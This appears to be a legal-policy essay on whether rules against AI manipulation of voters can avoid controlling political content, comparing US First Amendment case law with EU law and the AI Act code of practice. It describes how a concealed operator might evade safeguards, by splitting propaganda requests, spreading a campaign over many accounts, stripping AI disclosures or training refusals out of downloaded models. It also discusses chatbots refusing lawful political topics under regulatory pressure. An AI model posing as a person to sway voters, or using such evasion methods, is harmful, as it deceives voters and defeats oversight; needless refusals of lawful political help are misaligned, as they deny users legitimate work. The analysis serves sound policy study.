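In August 2025, Judge John Mendez struck down AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He found that it discriminated "based on content, viewpoint, and speaker", according to the Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025). The law covered fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, but not fakes that flattered one. It also required parodies to carry a label so large that it would have filled the screen on Kohls's video. Mendez rejected AB 2655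 because of Section 230, a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

California appealed in September 2025, and the two sides filed briefs in January and March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by HLLI, the legal group that represents Kohls. The *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) had defended AB 2839 before Mendez. On appeal, the *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) supports the challengers.

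In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters ruled that Montana's deepfake election law violates the First Amendment, siding with a political action committee accused of breaking it (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). Manney (2026) writes in *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* that the problem was again viewpoint discrimination. A legislature could fix that by covering flattering deepfakes too, but the law would still be content-based.

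These deepfake laws addressed an easier case than the concealed operator who uses a model to talk with two million voters. A deepfake shows a candidate saying something the candidate never said, and a court can check that. Much of the model's output is true, and under *Alvarez* the First Amendment would protect most of the false statements.

### When a duty to report is compelled speech

A law that makes a company publish something also regulates its speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold set out the three tests that a court might use:

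| Test | Where it applies | What the government must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict scrutiny | Most rules that dictate what someone must say | Narrow tailoring to a compelling interest |
| *Central Hudson* (1980) | Commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest, which the rule directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, without an undue burden |

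For years, courts applied the lenient *Zauderer* test to most factual disclosures required of businesses. That became less certain in 2018, when the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that required anti-abortion pregnancy centres to post notices about state services. The Court said *Zauderer* did not apply because abortion was not an "uncontroversial" topic. Companies now argue that other required disclosures are controversial, and they have sometimes won even when the dispute was scientific, as with cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate.

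*X Corp. v. Bonta* is the closest case on misinformation. California's AB 587, from 2022, required large social media companies to publish their terms of service and report twice a year to the attorney general on their content moderation, but it did not require anyone to remove posts. The reports had to explain whether and how a company's terms defined and addressed hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to include statistics on flagged content, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*.

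The trial judge let the law stand. In September 2024 a unanimous panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith (2024). The panel held that the reports were not commercial speech because they made every company reveal its "policy opinion about contentious issues" (quoted in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2024). It therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the reporting rules probably failed it. The panel suggested that a state could require companies to disclose moderation policies they already had. In February 2025 California settled and gave up the disputed reports, but kept the duty to publish terms of service.

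*NetChoice v. Bonta* is even more relevant to the EU code because it concerned risk assessments. NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, challenged California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which required companies to report on how their services might expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce that risk. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked this requirement because it made businesses "opine on and mitigate" a risk that came from lawful speech. The court did so even though the reports would go to the attorney general and stay confidential. In *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions*, the ACLU of Northern California welcomed the ruling but noted that privacy rules that do not depend on content are often constitutional.

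The case returned to the Ninth Circuit over other parts of the act. Smith (2026), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, lifted part of the trial court's order on 12 March. NetChoice had not met the high standard for blocking the act's coverage definition or its rule on estimating users' ages. But according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), the act's limits on using children's data were probably too vague, as was its ban on "dark patterns", designs that steer users into choices. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* argues that California could delete the vague terms and keep the ban on manipulation. The same three judges decided *X Corp.* and both NetChoice appeals. Their reading binds trial courts in the western states, but another circuit could disagree.

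The first ruling on compelled disclosure by AI developers was friendlier to the state. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and xAI argued that its real aim was to influence what models say. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it. He found nothing in the statute that suggested a plan to "regulate or censor models", as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes him. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, since they help customers compare products. But he chose the stricter *Central Hudson* test over *Zauderer*, and said xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning later. xAI appealed, and on 18 November it asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's ruling. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026),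 in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

Sokhansanj and Arnold think judges may be making an unstated distinction between two kinds of required disclosure. Requirements to explain how a product works tend to survive legal challenges, while requirements that make a company call its own product harmful, or adopt the government's view of a disputed subject, tend to fail. This distinction fits the California cases well. A duty to report on manipulation would involve both kinds of disclosure.

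### When pressure becomes coercion

Officials can violate the First Amendment without passing a law. After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York, urged them to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA). The NRA alleged that she also privately told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups.

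In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), all nine justices held that these allegations, if true, described a violation. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten a third party to punish or suppress views they dislike. Judges consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the message mentioned bad consequences, and whether the listener took it as a threat. The NRA still did not get damages, because in 2025 an appeals court gave Vullo immunity on the ground that the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

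If an American regulator sent a letter like the one Thierry Breton sent Elon Musk before Musk interviewed Trump, these factors would weigh against it. Pressure in a private meeting is harder to challenge. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also in 2024, the Supreme Court dismissed a case about federal pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not adequately connect particular officials to particular restrictions on their posts. Someone who suspected that officials had privately persuaded a developer to make its model avoid a subject would have the same difficulty.

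### Whether a model's output is protected speech

No US appeals court has definitively decided whether chatbot output is speech under the First Amendment. The best-known ruling came in a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot made by Character Technologies. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* quotes her as writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech.

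This ruling was narrower than a holding that chatbot output is not speech, though people often cite it as one. Conway limited it to that stage of the case and also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to WUFT (2025). AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticised her for leaving the matter in doubt. The parties then settled, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

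In October 2026, a widow suing OpenAI argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. She says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. xAI has challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in images. By September, the judge had ruled only that xAI waited too long to ask for an emergency order, without deciding whether the images are speech.

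The argument against protecting AI output as speech is that language models join words by probability, without any intent to communicate. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* draws this point from a well-known 2021 paper. Automated output also does not always count as speech. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a California judge found that personalised social media feeds for minors were a "mirror" of users' own interests and not speech.

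In *AI and the First Amendment*, Corbin Barthold (2026) argues that chatbot output is speech whether or not the machine has rights. Barthold, by then at NetChoice, later told a panel in Congress that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though Aristotle has no First Amendment rights (NetCaucus, 2026). The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 1965 to protect Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad by mail. Megan Iorio of EPIC, a privacy group often on the other side of these cases, told the same panel that some of what developers do is expressive but a lot of it is not.

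The listener's right will probably be enough to protect political conversations. A voter who asks a model about immigration is looking for ideas, and even Conway accepted that users have rights here. A court might protect the model's answer but give less protection to a chatbot's instructions for an attack.

### The European tests

Two courts matter in Europe. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among 46 countries. The EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg applies the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which must protect any right it shares with the Convention at least as well as the Convention does.

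Article 10 of the Convention protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information and ideas. The Strasbourg court has held since 1976 that this includes ideas that offend, shock or disturb. But the article itself allows limits, which must pass three tests:

1. The limit must have a basis in law that is clear enough for people to foresee what it requires of them.
2. It must have a lawful purpose from a list that includes national security, preventing disorder and protecting the rights of others.
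3. It must be "necessary in a democratic society", which means that it answers a pressing social need and is proportionate.

Article 11 of the Charter protects much the same freedom, and Article 52(1) sets the conditions for limiting it. A limit must be provided for by law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be proportionate. It must also be necessary and genuinely serve either a general interest that the EU recognises or the protection of others' rights. A court asks whether the measure can achieve its aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the burden. Whether a rule mentions a topic matters less than in the US, although the Strasbourg court gives governments little room to restrict political debate.

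Neither the European Court of Human Rights nor the EU Court of Justice has decided whether the right to free expression, in Article 10 of the European Convention and Article 11 of the EU Charter, covers a chatbot's answers. This question matters less than in the US, because European restrictions on protected speech do not have to pass a test as demanding as strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

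Unlike freedom of expression, freedom of thought cannot be limited under the Convention. Article 9 allows limits only on how people manifest their religion or beliefs. Article 10 of the Charter protects the same right. In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's expert on freedom of religion or belief, argued that the right protects people from having their thoughts improperly altered. Council of Europe ministers warned in 2019 that personalised algorithmic persuasion could weaken people's ability to form opinions independently.

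This lets European regulators argue that limiting manipulation protects a fundamental right of the listener, an argument with no real American equivalent. Judges have developed the right very little, though, and it is hard to apply because it is absolute. A court cannot balance an absolute right against anything else, so treating ordinary persuasion as a violation would make election campaigns unlawful. The right can therefore only protect against influence that bypasses a person's judgement, and judges would have to define "distortion" more clearly than the code does.

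### Why elections justify more in Europe

The Convention also requires states to hold free elections under conditions that ensure "the free expression of the opinion of the people". In *Bowman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the Strasbourg court said that the right to free elections can conflict with free speech, and that a state may restrict some speech before a vote that it could not normally restrict. The court still ruled against the UK because it had barred an anti-abortion campaigner from spending more than £5 on leaflets about the candidates.

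European and US law differ most clearly on political spending. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights voted nine to eight to uphold Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, accepting that the ban kept wealthy groups from dominating debate. The US Supreme Court had called that kind of reasoning "wholly foreign to the First Amendment" in 1976, and in 2010 it struck down limits on companies' independent election spending. But it upheld rules requiring advertisers to say who paid, so American legislatures have more freedom to require disclosure of a campaign's sponsor than to limit the campaign.

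France went further in 2018 with a law that lets a judge order a halt to false or misleading online claims that could affect the vote in the three months before a national election. The law applies only if people spread the claims deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. The Constitutional Council approved it but required that the falsehood and the risk to the vote both be obvious, and excluded opinions, parodies and exaggerations. A US court would probably still find the law content-based and ask why rebuttal was not enough.

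The EU banned the Russian state broadcaster RT in March 2022, and its General Court upheld the ban that July as a proportionate response to propaganda supporting the invasion of Ukraine. Under the US Supreme Court's 1965 ruling on communist mail, the US government would have had to justify denying RT to Americans who wanted to watch it.

European judges do not always defer to governments. During the 1999 presidential election, a lawyer in Ukraine passed round copies of a forged newspaper that claimed the president had died, and he was convicted for it. The Strasbourg court found that the conviction violated Article 10, in part because he had not written the story and few people had seen it. The French law would not cover his conduct, because he used no automation and had only a handful of copies.

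### The code's manipulation duty in an American statute

If a US state copied the code's duty into law, developers of frontier models would have to assess harmful manipulation under the code's definition, test their models on people, set risk tiers, and report to a state office. They would also have to change or hold back any model that posed an unacceptable risk. No US court has considered such a law, so these predictions are inferences from the cases above.

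| Part of the duty | Likely result in a US court | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclose existing rules on political use | Upheld | The *X Corp.* panel suggested that states may require this |
| Run persuasion tests and report the figures | Probably upheld | Facts about a product, as with training data |
| Explain whether the model distorts beliefs and why the risk is acceptable | Probably struck down | Makes the company give an opinion on lawful speech, as in *NetChoice* |
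| Consider false or hateful content as a source of risk | Probably struck down | Nearly the same categories as in *X Corp.* |
| Change or hold back a model that persuades too well | Almost certainly struck down for political speech | Restricts lawful argument because of its effect on opinion |

The second row is the least certain of the five. A statement that a model moved opinion by ten points in a survey is factual, and a business customer might want to know it. But the state would be requiring that fact because it considers persuasion dangerous, which brings the disclosure closer to a warning label. The word "distortion" is also a problem, since the Ninth Circuit has already found a ban on manipulative design too vague. The legislature would also have to write the law so that a court could strike one part and keep the rest, because Mendez found no portion of AB 2839 he could save and struck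 down the whole law.

Defenders of the statute could reasonably answer that it regulates product safety without favouring a viewpoint, since a test of persuasion counts shifts to the left and right equally and the company sets its own tiers. The law would also cover scams and health advice, and a challenger who attacks a whole statute must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the valid ones. NetChoice failed to do that for parts of the children's code in March. Courts also do not always exempt a company's opinions from disclosure law. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that judges have applied the lenient *Zauderer* test to a federal rule that made companies explain why they were buying back their own shares, an explanation that involves judgement as much as fact.

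This argument might persuade a court to uphold the measure in the third row, especially outside the Ninth Circuit, but it is much weaker for the measure in the last row. A state that keeps a model from voters because its arguments persuade them is treating persuasion itself as the danger, and no reading of *Alvarez* or *Reed* seems to allow that.

In the EU, the duties to assess and report would probably survive a free-speech challenge, because they have a lawful purpose and leave companies a wide choice of methods. In November 2025 the General Court rejected Amazon's claim that the DSA's duties for the largest platforms violated its Charter rights, including freedom of expression, although that case concerned an online shop and not political speech. The duties are most open to challenge on the requirement that limits on speech have a clear basis in law. Only the voluntary code names manipulation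 as a systemic risk, and it does not define "distortion". If the Commission fined a company for releasing a model that was too persuasive, the company could plausibly argue that it could not have known where the limit was. A demand that a model stop discussing lawful political opinions would probably also fail the proportionality test.

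## Whether manipulation can be regulated without controlling content

A sceptic can argue that any rule against manipulation by AI models will end up governing their political content, whatever its drafters intend:

1. A language model manipulates people through words.
2. To call that influence harmful, someone needs a standard for which beliefs, or which ways of reaching them, are legitimate.
3. To reduce the influence, a company has to change what its model says.
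4. A government that makes companies do this is deciding which lawful topics, claims or viewpoints a model may express, which is content control.

If the argument is sound, the EU cannot keep manipulation in its code of practice without some censorship, and American legislators were right to leave it out of their bills.

### Where the argument is weak

A chatbot influences people through words, but the concealed operator in the voter example also relies on a false identity, enough computing power for two million conversations, and perhaps a file on each voter. A rule can regulate any of these without restricting the chatbot's arguments.

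The sceptic is partly right that calling influence harmful requires a standard of legitimate belief. The code, for example, uses the word "distortion" without defining it. But a voter who thinks she is talking to a retired nurse from Rotterdam when she is talking to software is wrong about a plain fact, whatever anyone thinks of the software's arguments.

The claim that a company has to change what its model says is the weakest of the four, and the code is evidence against it. Measure 5.1, in the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, lets a company choose its safeguards. Some of them, such as output filters and trained refusals, affect the model's answers, but a company can instead open access in stages or give AI agents identifications so that others can recognise them.

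After Grok insulted Polish politicians, Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said, "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence," according to Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025). On that view, restricting a model's output violates nobody's freedom of speech. But human rights law protects the right of the model's human readers to receive information, whatever the medium, as Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2025) point out in *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"*.

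So the sceptic's conclusion holds for some rules but not others. On a strict test, a rule is independent of content only if an official can apply it without knowing what the conversation was about, which side the model took, whether its claims were true or how convincing they were. One way to check is to imagine that the operator's messages all supported the other candidate, and then that they all advertised shoes. If either change would alter the official's decision, the rule depends on content.

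### Testing and reporting

A testing duty requires the provider to measure and report how much its model changes people's opinions, in whatever direction. The test does not depend on the topic, so the provider could also run it on opinions about consumer products such as shoes.

Testing a model's persuasiveness would not by itself stop the concealed operator, who could still buy access to the model. But the provider would know before release that it needed other safeguards, and the AI Office would have test results to question.

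A company that wanted a low score could choose subjects on which people seldom change their minds, keep the conversations short, or test the model with its safeguards on. The code makes the last of these harder, because the report to the AI Office must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. Outside evaluators should also get access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the scores has a drawback, because a ranking of persuasive models is useful to anyone planning a covert campaign.

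The harder problem is how a company responds to a high score. Under Measure 4.2, it may not release a model whose risk is unacceptable. It could monitor for mass campaigns, which would not change the model's answers. Or it could make the model worse at arguing, which would probably mean telling users less, since models persuade mainly by supplying many checkable claims. A neutral measurement would then have led to a restriction on content. A testing duty therefore passes the strict test only if the law does not require companies to make their models less persuasive.

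### Concealment and disclosure

The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act's transparency rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Providers must make chatbots recognisable as AI and mark generated content so that software can detect it. A legislature could go further and forbid anyone to have a model pose as a human, or require campaigns to name their sponsor.

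These rules fit the voter case well. The operator breaks them every time the model claims to be a neighbour, and an investigator can establish this without examining any statements about the candidates. Disclosure hardly reduces persuasion, so the rules' main benefit here would be to give the authorities grounds to act.

Operators can get around disclosure rules in several ways. They can use a program to delete any sentence that mentions AI from the model's messages. The EU AI Act's duty to label text on matters of public interest applies to published text, which may not include private conversations. The duty also exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

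Hidden marks in AI-generated text are a partial answer. *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (Masnick, August 2026) describes how Anthropic marks text. The model slightly favours certain words where several would do, and someone with the key can find the pattern if the text is long enough. Editing may remove the pattern, and a text message to a voter is probably too short to show it.

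Masnick mainly worries that people hostile to AI will misuse the marks. A mark shows only that someone used AI, so it can be used to accuse a writer who merely had a draft checked. Anthropic marks text worldwide, saying it has no durable way to limit the marks to EU users, a claim Masnick doubts. Rules on naming sponsors carry a related risk, because a rule that exposes a foreign intelligence service can also expose a dissident with good reasons for staying anonymous.

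### Personal data and targeting

The EU's Political Advertising Regulation has applied in full since October 2025. Anyone who uses someone's personal data to target political advertising online needs that person's explicit consent for that purpose, and may not build profiles from sensitive data such as religion or political opinions.

Requiring consent for personalisation would make it unlawful for an operator to buy a list of voters sorted by their likely views and tailor the start of each conversation to them without their consent. It would do much less once the conversation began. If a voter mentions that her rent has gone up, the model will talk about rent, and a rule against that would make a chatbot worse at discussing anything. The benefit would also be modest, since personalisation added less than half a point to persuasion in the largest experiments. Operators could also get consent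 through a tick box at the end of an online quiz, or do without it and guess a good deal about a voter from a postcode.

The EU's Political Advertising Regulation bans no opinion, yet Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU in 2025 and blamed its requirements. Established parties can still reach voters through their members and the press, but a new party may have relied on cheap online advertisements. On 4 November 2026 Commissioner Michael McGrath met interested groups to discuss how to clarify the rules and make compliance easier, according to the European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026). A model provider that faced costly duties whenever its model discussed politics might likewise stop it from doing so.

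General data protection law applies equally to advertising for shoes and for candidates, so it passes the strict test. The regulation on political advertising fails because someone has to decide what counts as political. But it treats all parties alike, so it is much less dangerous than a rule that targets particular viewpoints.

### Access limits and coordinated accounts

If the operator's campaign lasts six weeks, it involves about 47,600 conversations a day, or 33 a minute around the clock. A provider can easily notice a new customer running that many. It can also limit how fast new accounts grow, verify the identity of large customers, and look for accounts that share payment details or standing instructions. Measure 5.1 mentions access for vetted users, and Measure 3.5 mentions analysing metadata (such as times and volumes of use) in ways that preserve privacy.

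Of the rules considered here, these probably offer the best chance of catching the concealed operator, because they target the scale and secrecy that distinguish his campaign from a neighbour's opinions. A careful operator could hide the campaign by spreading it over 1,000 accounts. Each would hold 48 conversations a day, which looks like customer service for a small shop, so the provider would have to connect the accounts. If he ran a downloadable model on rented computers, the provider would have no accounts to examine. Refusals have the same weakness, since people can often train them out of a model they have downloaded.

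Vetting also gives the provider power over campaigns. The provider could approve the governing party's campaign quickly and delay a protest movement's until after the vote. Under close monitoring, users may also hesitate to discuss politics with a model if they think someone is keeping records.

A limit on volume passes the strict test because it can be enforced without reading content. Checking whether a customer's instructions tell the model to lie about its identity goes further, because someone has to read them, but that person can ignore the politics. Vetting needs published, uniform criteria and an appeal quick enough to matter before polling day.

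### Refusals and output filters

A model trained to decline requests for political persuasion would refuse the operator's first instruction. Such training is the most direct safeguard against the campaign, but it also restricts legitimate users the most. For example, the model would refuse to help a village council candidate with a speech.

Whether regulating manipulation means controlling content depends largely on what the model refuses to say or a filter changes. A model that won't claim to be human is following a rule about concealment. A filter that corrects the date of an election relies on an official fact that all parties accept. Such corrections are needed. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports that a test of seven chatbots before the US midterms found that 14 percent of their October answers on voting logistics were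 wrong or outdated. But when a model refuses to argue about immigration, or a filter blocks lawful claims as misleading, somebody has made a political judgement.

Operators can get around refusals by describing propaganda as market research or by asking for it in small pieces. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that withstand such attempts, so a company that relies on refusals has a reason to refuse similar requests too, many of which will come from students, journalists and campaign volunteers.

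Filters are also easy to misuse once they exist, because adding another subject takes little work. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt report that a Turkish court partially blocked Grok in July 2025 over answers the court considered insulting to President Erdoğan, Atatürk and religious values. A company that wants to avoid a similar block can add the president to the subjects it filters.

### How the code could encourage refusals

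The code lets companies choose refusals as a safeguard and requires them to report which ones they have chosen. Under Measure 7.1, the specification they give the AI Office includes "listing topics on which the model is intended to refuse instructions". The code does not require the list to include any political topic.

Companies could still feel pressure to add content restrictions, because they have to persuade an office that can fine them that the risk of manipulation is acceptable. They can easily present refusing a topic as a precaution, while their reports don't show the useful answers that users never received. For example, a company facing a fine of up to €600 million might expect to lose €5 million a year in business by refusing all requests for campaign material. If its lawyers think this would lower the yearly chance of a maximum fine by one percentage point, refusing would save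 it an expected €6 million a year. The company would come out ahead by a calculation that leaves out the harm to users who wanted help with a speech.

The pressure could grow as companies copy one another. The code's glossary defines best practice as what providers accept among themselves, and the state of the art as something beyond that. Once most large providers refuse to give voting advice, a provider that still gives it may have to explain why, even though no official would have demanded that providers refuse.

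A Dutch case shows how this might begin. A week before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with two established online voting tools. According to *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56 percent of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80 percent. Some parties almost never came first, even when the user's views matched theirs exactly.

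That is a serious defect, and the authority could identify it without favoring any party because it judged the chatbots against the user's own views. But it called on the companies to prevent their chatbots from being used for voting advice, which removes a lawful topic, instead of asking them to fix the matching. Firstpost's *Don't let AI chatbots tell you how to vote* notes that all four companies had signed the EU code in whole or in part, and the authority shared its findings with the Commission. A regulator had therefore publicly suggested a topic for the companies' chatbots to refuse, though it had not ordered them to do so.

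Campaigners can add to the pressure. After testing ChatGPT and Gemini during Hungary's 2026 election, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe called for "stronger safeguards" on election questions, according to MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026). Providers could respond by making answers more accurate, but refusing to answer would be easier.

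Critics of the EU's risk duties expect companies to remove too much content. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt argue that the code's references to "radicalising" and "hateful" content could cover ordinary opinions on immigration, Gaza or gender identity. Tech Policy Press' *Safeguarding Freedom of Expression in the AI Era* asks whether generating material that promotes a protest would count as a systemic risk. A single protest leaflet plainly would not meet the Act's definition, but a cautious compliance department might block it anyway to avoid testing the limit. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that authorities have previously used public health and security to justify restricting speech, and that the AI Office belongs to the Commission, a political body.

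The evidence so far does not confirm the prediction. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt's own research found that models had become less likely to refuse controversial topics since 2024, although they still blocked some lawful requests about abortion, transgender athletes and Taiwan. But that research predates the Commission's power to fine providers, so it can't show how companies behave under that threat.

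The code does contain some protection. One of its recitals encourages precise safeguards that preserve a model's useful abilities. Measure 7.2 also requires companies to report whether outsiders influenced the decision to release a model, and Measure 1.1 counts governments among those outsiders. These reports could create a record of official pressure, but they go to the AI Office, which might be the source of that pressure. Publishing them, along with the list of refused topics, would be a better safeguard.

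### Whether EU law already forbids new content rules

Husovec argues that the Commission may not use the DSA's risk duties to create new bans on lawful content, and this is the best legal answer to the fear of censorship. He first distinguishes assessing a risk from acting on it. Platforms must assess even the risks from lawful falsehoods, but this duty does not require them to suppress everything they assess.

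The Commission can demand only what the legislature empowered it to demand under Article 35. Under the EU Charter, a limit on free expression needs a basis in law. Under the DSA, parliaments decide which content is illegal, and regulators only carry out those decisions. If the Commission told platforms to suppress a lawful opinion, it would be making a content rule that no parliament had passed and taking a power that member states had kept for themselves. Even if the demand were proportionate, the Commission would lack the authority to make it.

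Husovec therefore argues that the Commission can ask platforms to remove war propaganda, or show it to fewer people, where the law bans it. For lawful disinformation, the Commission can demand only content-neutral measures, such as "circuit breakers" that slow the spread of posts in general. If those fail, it is up to parliaments to decide whether to go further.

His line is not always easy to draw. He counts fact-checking as a neutral measure, though a fact-checker has to judge what a post claims. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines have a similar problem. According to The Decoder's summary, platforms should make AI-generated content identifiable and ensure that it is based on reliable sources. An official can check the first without reading the content closely, but the second requires someone to decide which sources are reliable. The Commission is now revising the guidelines to deal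 with generative AI and more sophisticated manipulation, and invited comments until 23 November, according to its *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*. Rules on design are easier to keep neutral. One example is a planned ban on ten manipulative features of online services, reported in Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026).

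Most of Husovec's argument should also apply to the AI Act, though no court has considered the question. Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks, but it does not authorise the Commission to list opinions that models may not express. The Charter applies as it does under the DSA. A voluntary code has even less authority to create content rules than the DSA does.

The limit may be stricter for AI models. Under the DSA, the Commission can rely on a large body of law that defines illegal content. The nearest equivalent for manipulation is the narrow ban in Article 5 of the AI Act, which CDT Europe (2024) sees as protecting people's right to hold opinions. The Commission has no legislative decision to enforce against a persuasive model outside the few cases this ban covers.

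The argument is harder to apply to AI models than to platforms, because a provider cannot leave its model's answers alone the way a platform can leave a post alone. The provider's training choices already shape what the model says about immigration, and almost any change to the model affects some answers. The Commission could respect Husovec's limit by demanding safeguards around the model, such as account checks, and leaving changes to the model's answers to the provider.

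The argument also applies only to the Commission. Husovec accepts that companies may go further than the law requires and ban lawful content under their own terms. The argument would therefore rule out an explicit order to refuse a political topic, but not a company's decision to refuse the topic to satisfy its regulator.

### What neutral rules would miss

Other critics object that such rules do too little. The owner of a popular assistant might want it to favour lower taxes. The assistant could disclose that it is an AI, use no personal data and make only true statements, and everybody could know who owns it. It would break none of the neutral rules, yet it might influence far more people than the concealed operator could reach. These critics conclude that the rules restrain outsiders who rent a model but not its owner.

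Some evidence suggests that an owner can easily create such a lean. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) examined a feature on X that lets users ask Grok to explain a post. The researchers used X's published instructions and gave Grok 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok's statements supported the post's position 35 percent of the time for pro-choice posts and more than half the time for pro-life posts, a gap the researchers estimated at 24 percentage points.

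They then removed the instructions one at a time. About 20 points of the gap came from a single guideline, which instructed Grok to provide "truthful and based insights" and to challenge mainstream narratives. The guideline did not mention abortion. The study was small, covered one topic, and used another AI model to classify the answers, but comparing results with and without the guideline provides good evidence of what caused the lean.

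The researchers also simulated a social network in which a model edits people's posts and slightly changes the opinions they express. In some simulations, average opinion eventually moved up to 8.9 times as far as the model's edits had initially moved it, because users then influenced one another. The size of that effect depends on the simulation's assumptions. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that EU law would probably not treat such biases as systemic risks. The code's definition of harmful manipulation would probably cover such a bias only if it was deliberate.

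One reply from defenders of neutral rules is to make companies publish their models' instructions and intended behaviour. The Grok study supports this, since the researchers could find the guideline only because X had made it public. But nobody could have predicted the effect on abortion posts by reading the guideline, so outsiders also need to run the model with and without each instruction. Even then, an owner who expects such tests can train the bias into the model, leaving no instruction for researchers to remove.

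Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt prefer competition. If people can choose among many models, including open-source ones, no single owner or government controls what everyone hears. This would help against one owner with an agenda, but less against biases that models share. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from five families leaned in largely similar directions when they edited posts, perhaps because the models had learned from much the same text. The four chatbots in the Dutch test also kept returning to the same two parties. More open-source models would also help the concealed operator, since no provider could watch how he used them.

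Another option is to test whether a model treats political sides alike. Evaluators make the same request from opposing positions, such as an essay for and against a wealth tax, and compare how often the model complies and how thorough its answers are. Anthropic published such a test in November 2025. These tests can show that a model helps one side and lectures the other. They are less useful when the evidence favours one side, because equally confident essays for and against vaccination would mislead readers. They also work best with two sides, which makes them harder to apply in countries like the Netherlands, where parliament has more than a dozen parties.

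### Who judges even-handedness

Officials are poor judges of whether a model treats politicians fairly, because they work for some of those politicians. Companies have an interest in passing their own tests. Anthropic, for example, used one of its own models as the main grader, and such a grader may share the political bias it is supposed to detect. An independent expert body would be better, but experts also disagree. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, whose criticism Hacker and colleagues review, point out that different disciplines can describe the same systemic risk in incompatible ways, and that regulators have no principled way to choose between them.

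It therefore makes sense to have more than one judge. Companies could publish the questions and the model's complete answers, and groups with opposing politics could score them separately. If conservative and progressive graders both found that a model favoured the same side, the company would have trouble dismissing the result. If they disagreed, readers would at least know why. Fines should not depend on the scores, because whoever set the passing mark would then be deciding how models may discuss politics.

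Some narrower tests avoid much of this dispute. The Dutch authority checked chatbots' recommendations against the views users had entered, so nobody had to define a balanced answer about immigration. People can still argue about how the voting tools describe each party's position, but parties can correct those descriptions in public.

### Which rules pass the strict test

The table applies the test to rules that a government might impose, by law or by pressure. A company may still adopt any of them voluntarily.

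| Rule | Result | Reason or necessary safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test persuasion and report the figures | Passes | The law must not require a less persuasive model after a high score |
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI, and do not let it pose as a person | Passes | Identity is a fact unrelated to the message |
| Follow general limits on personal data | Passes | The limits apply to every subject |
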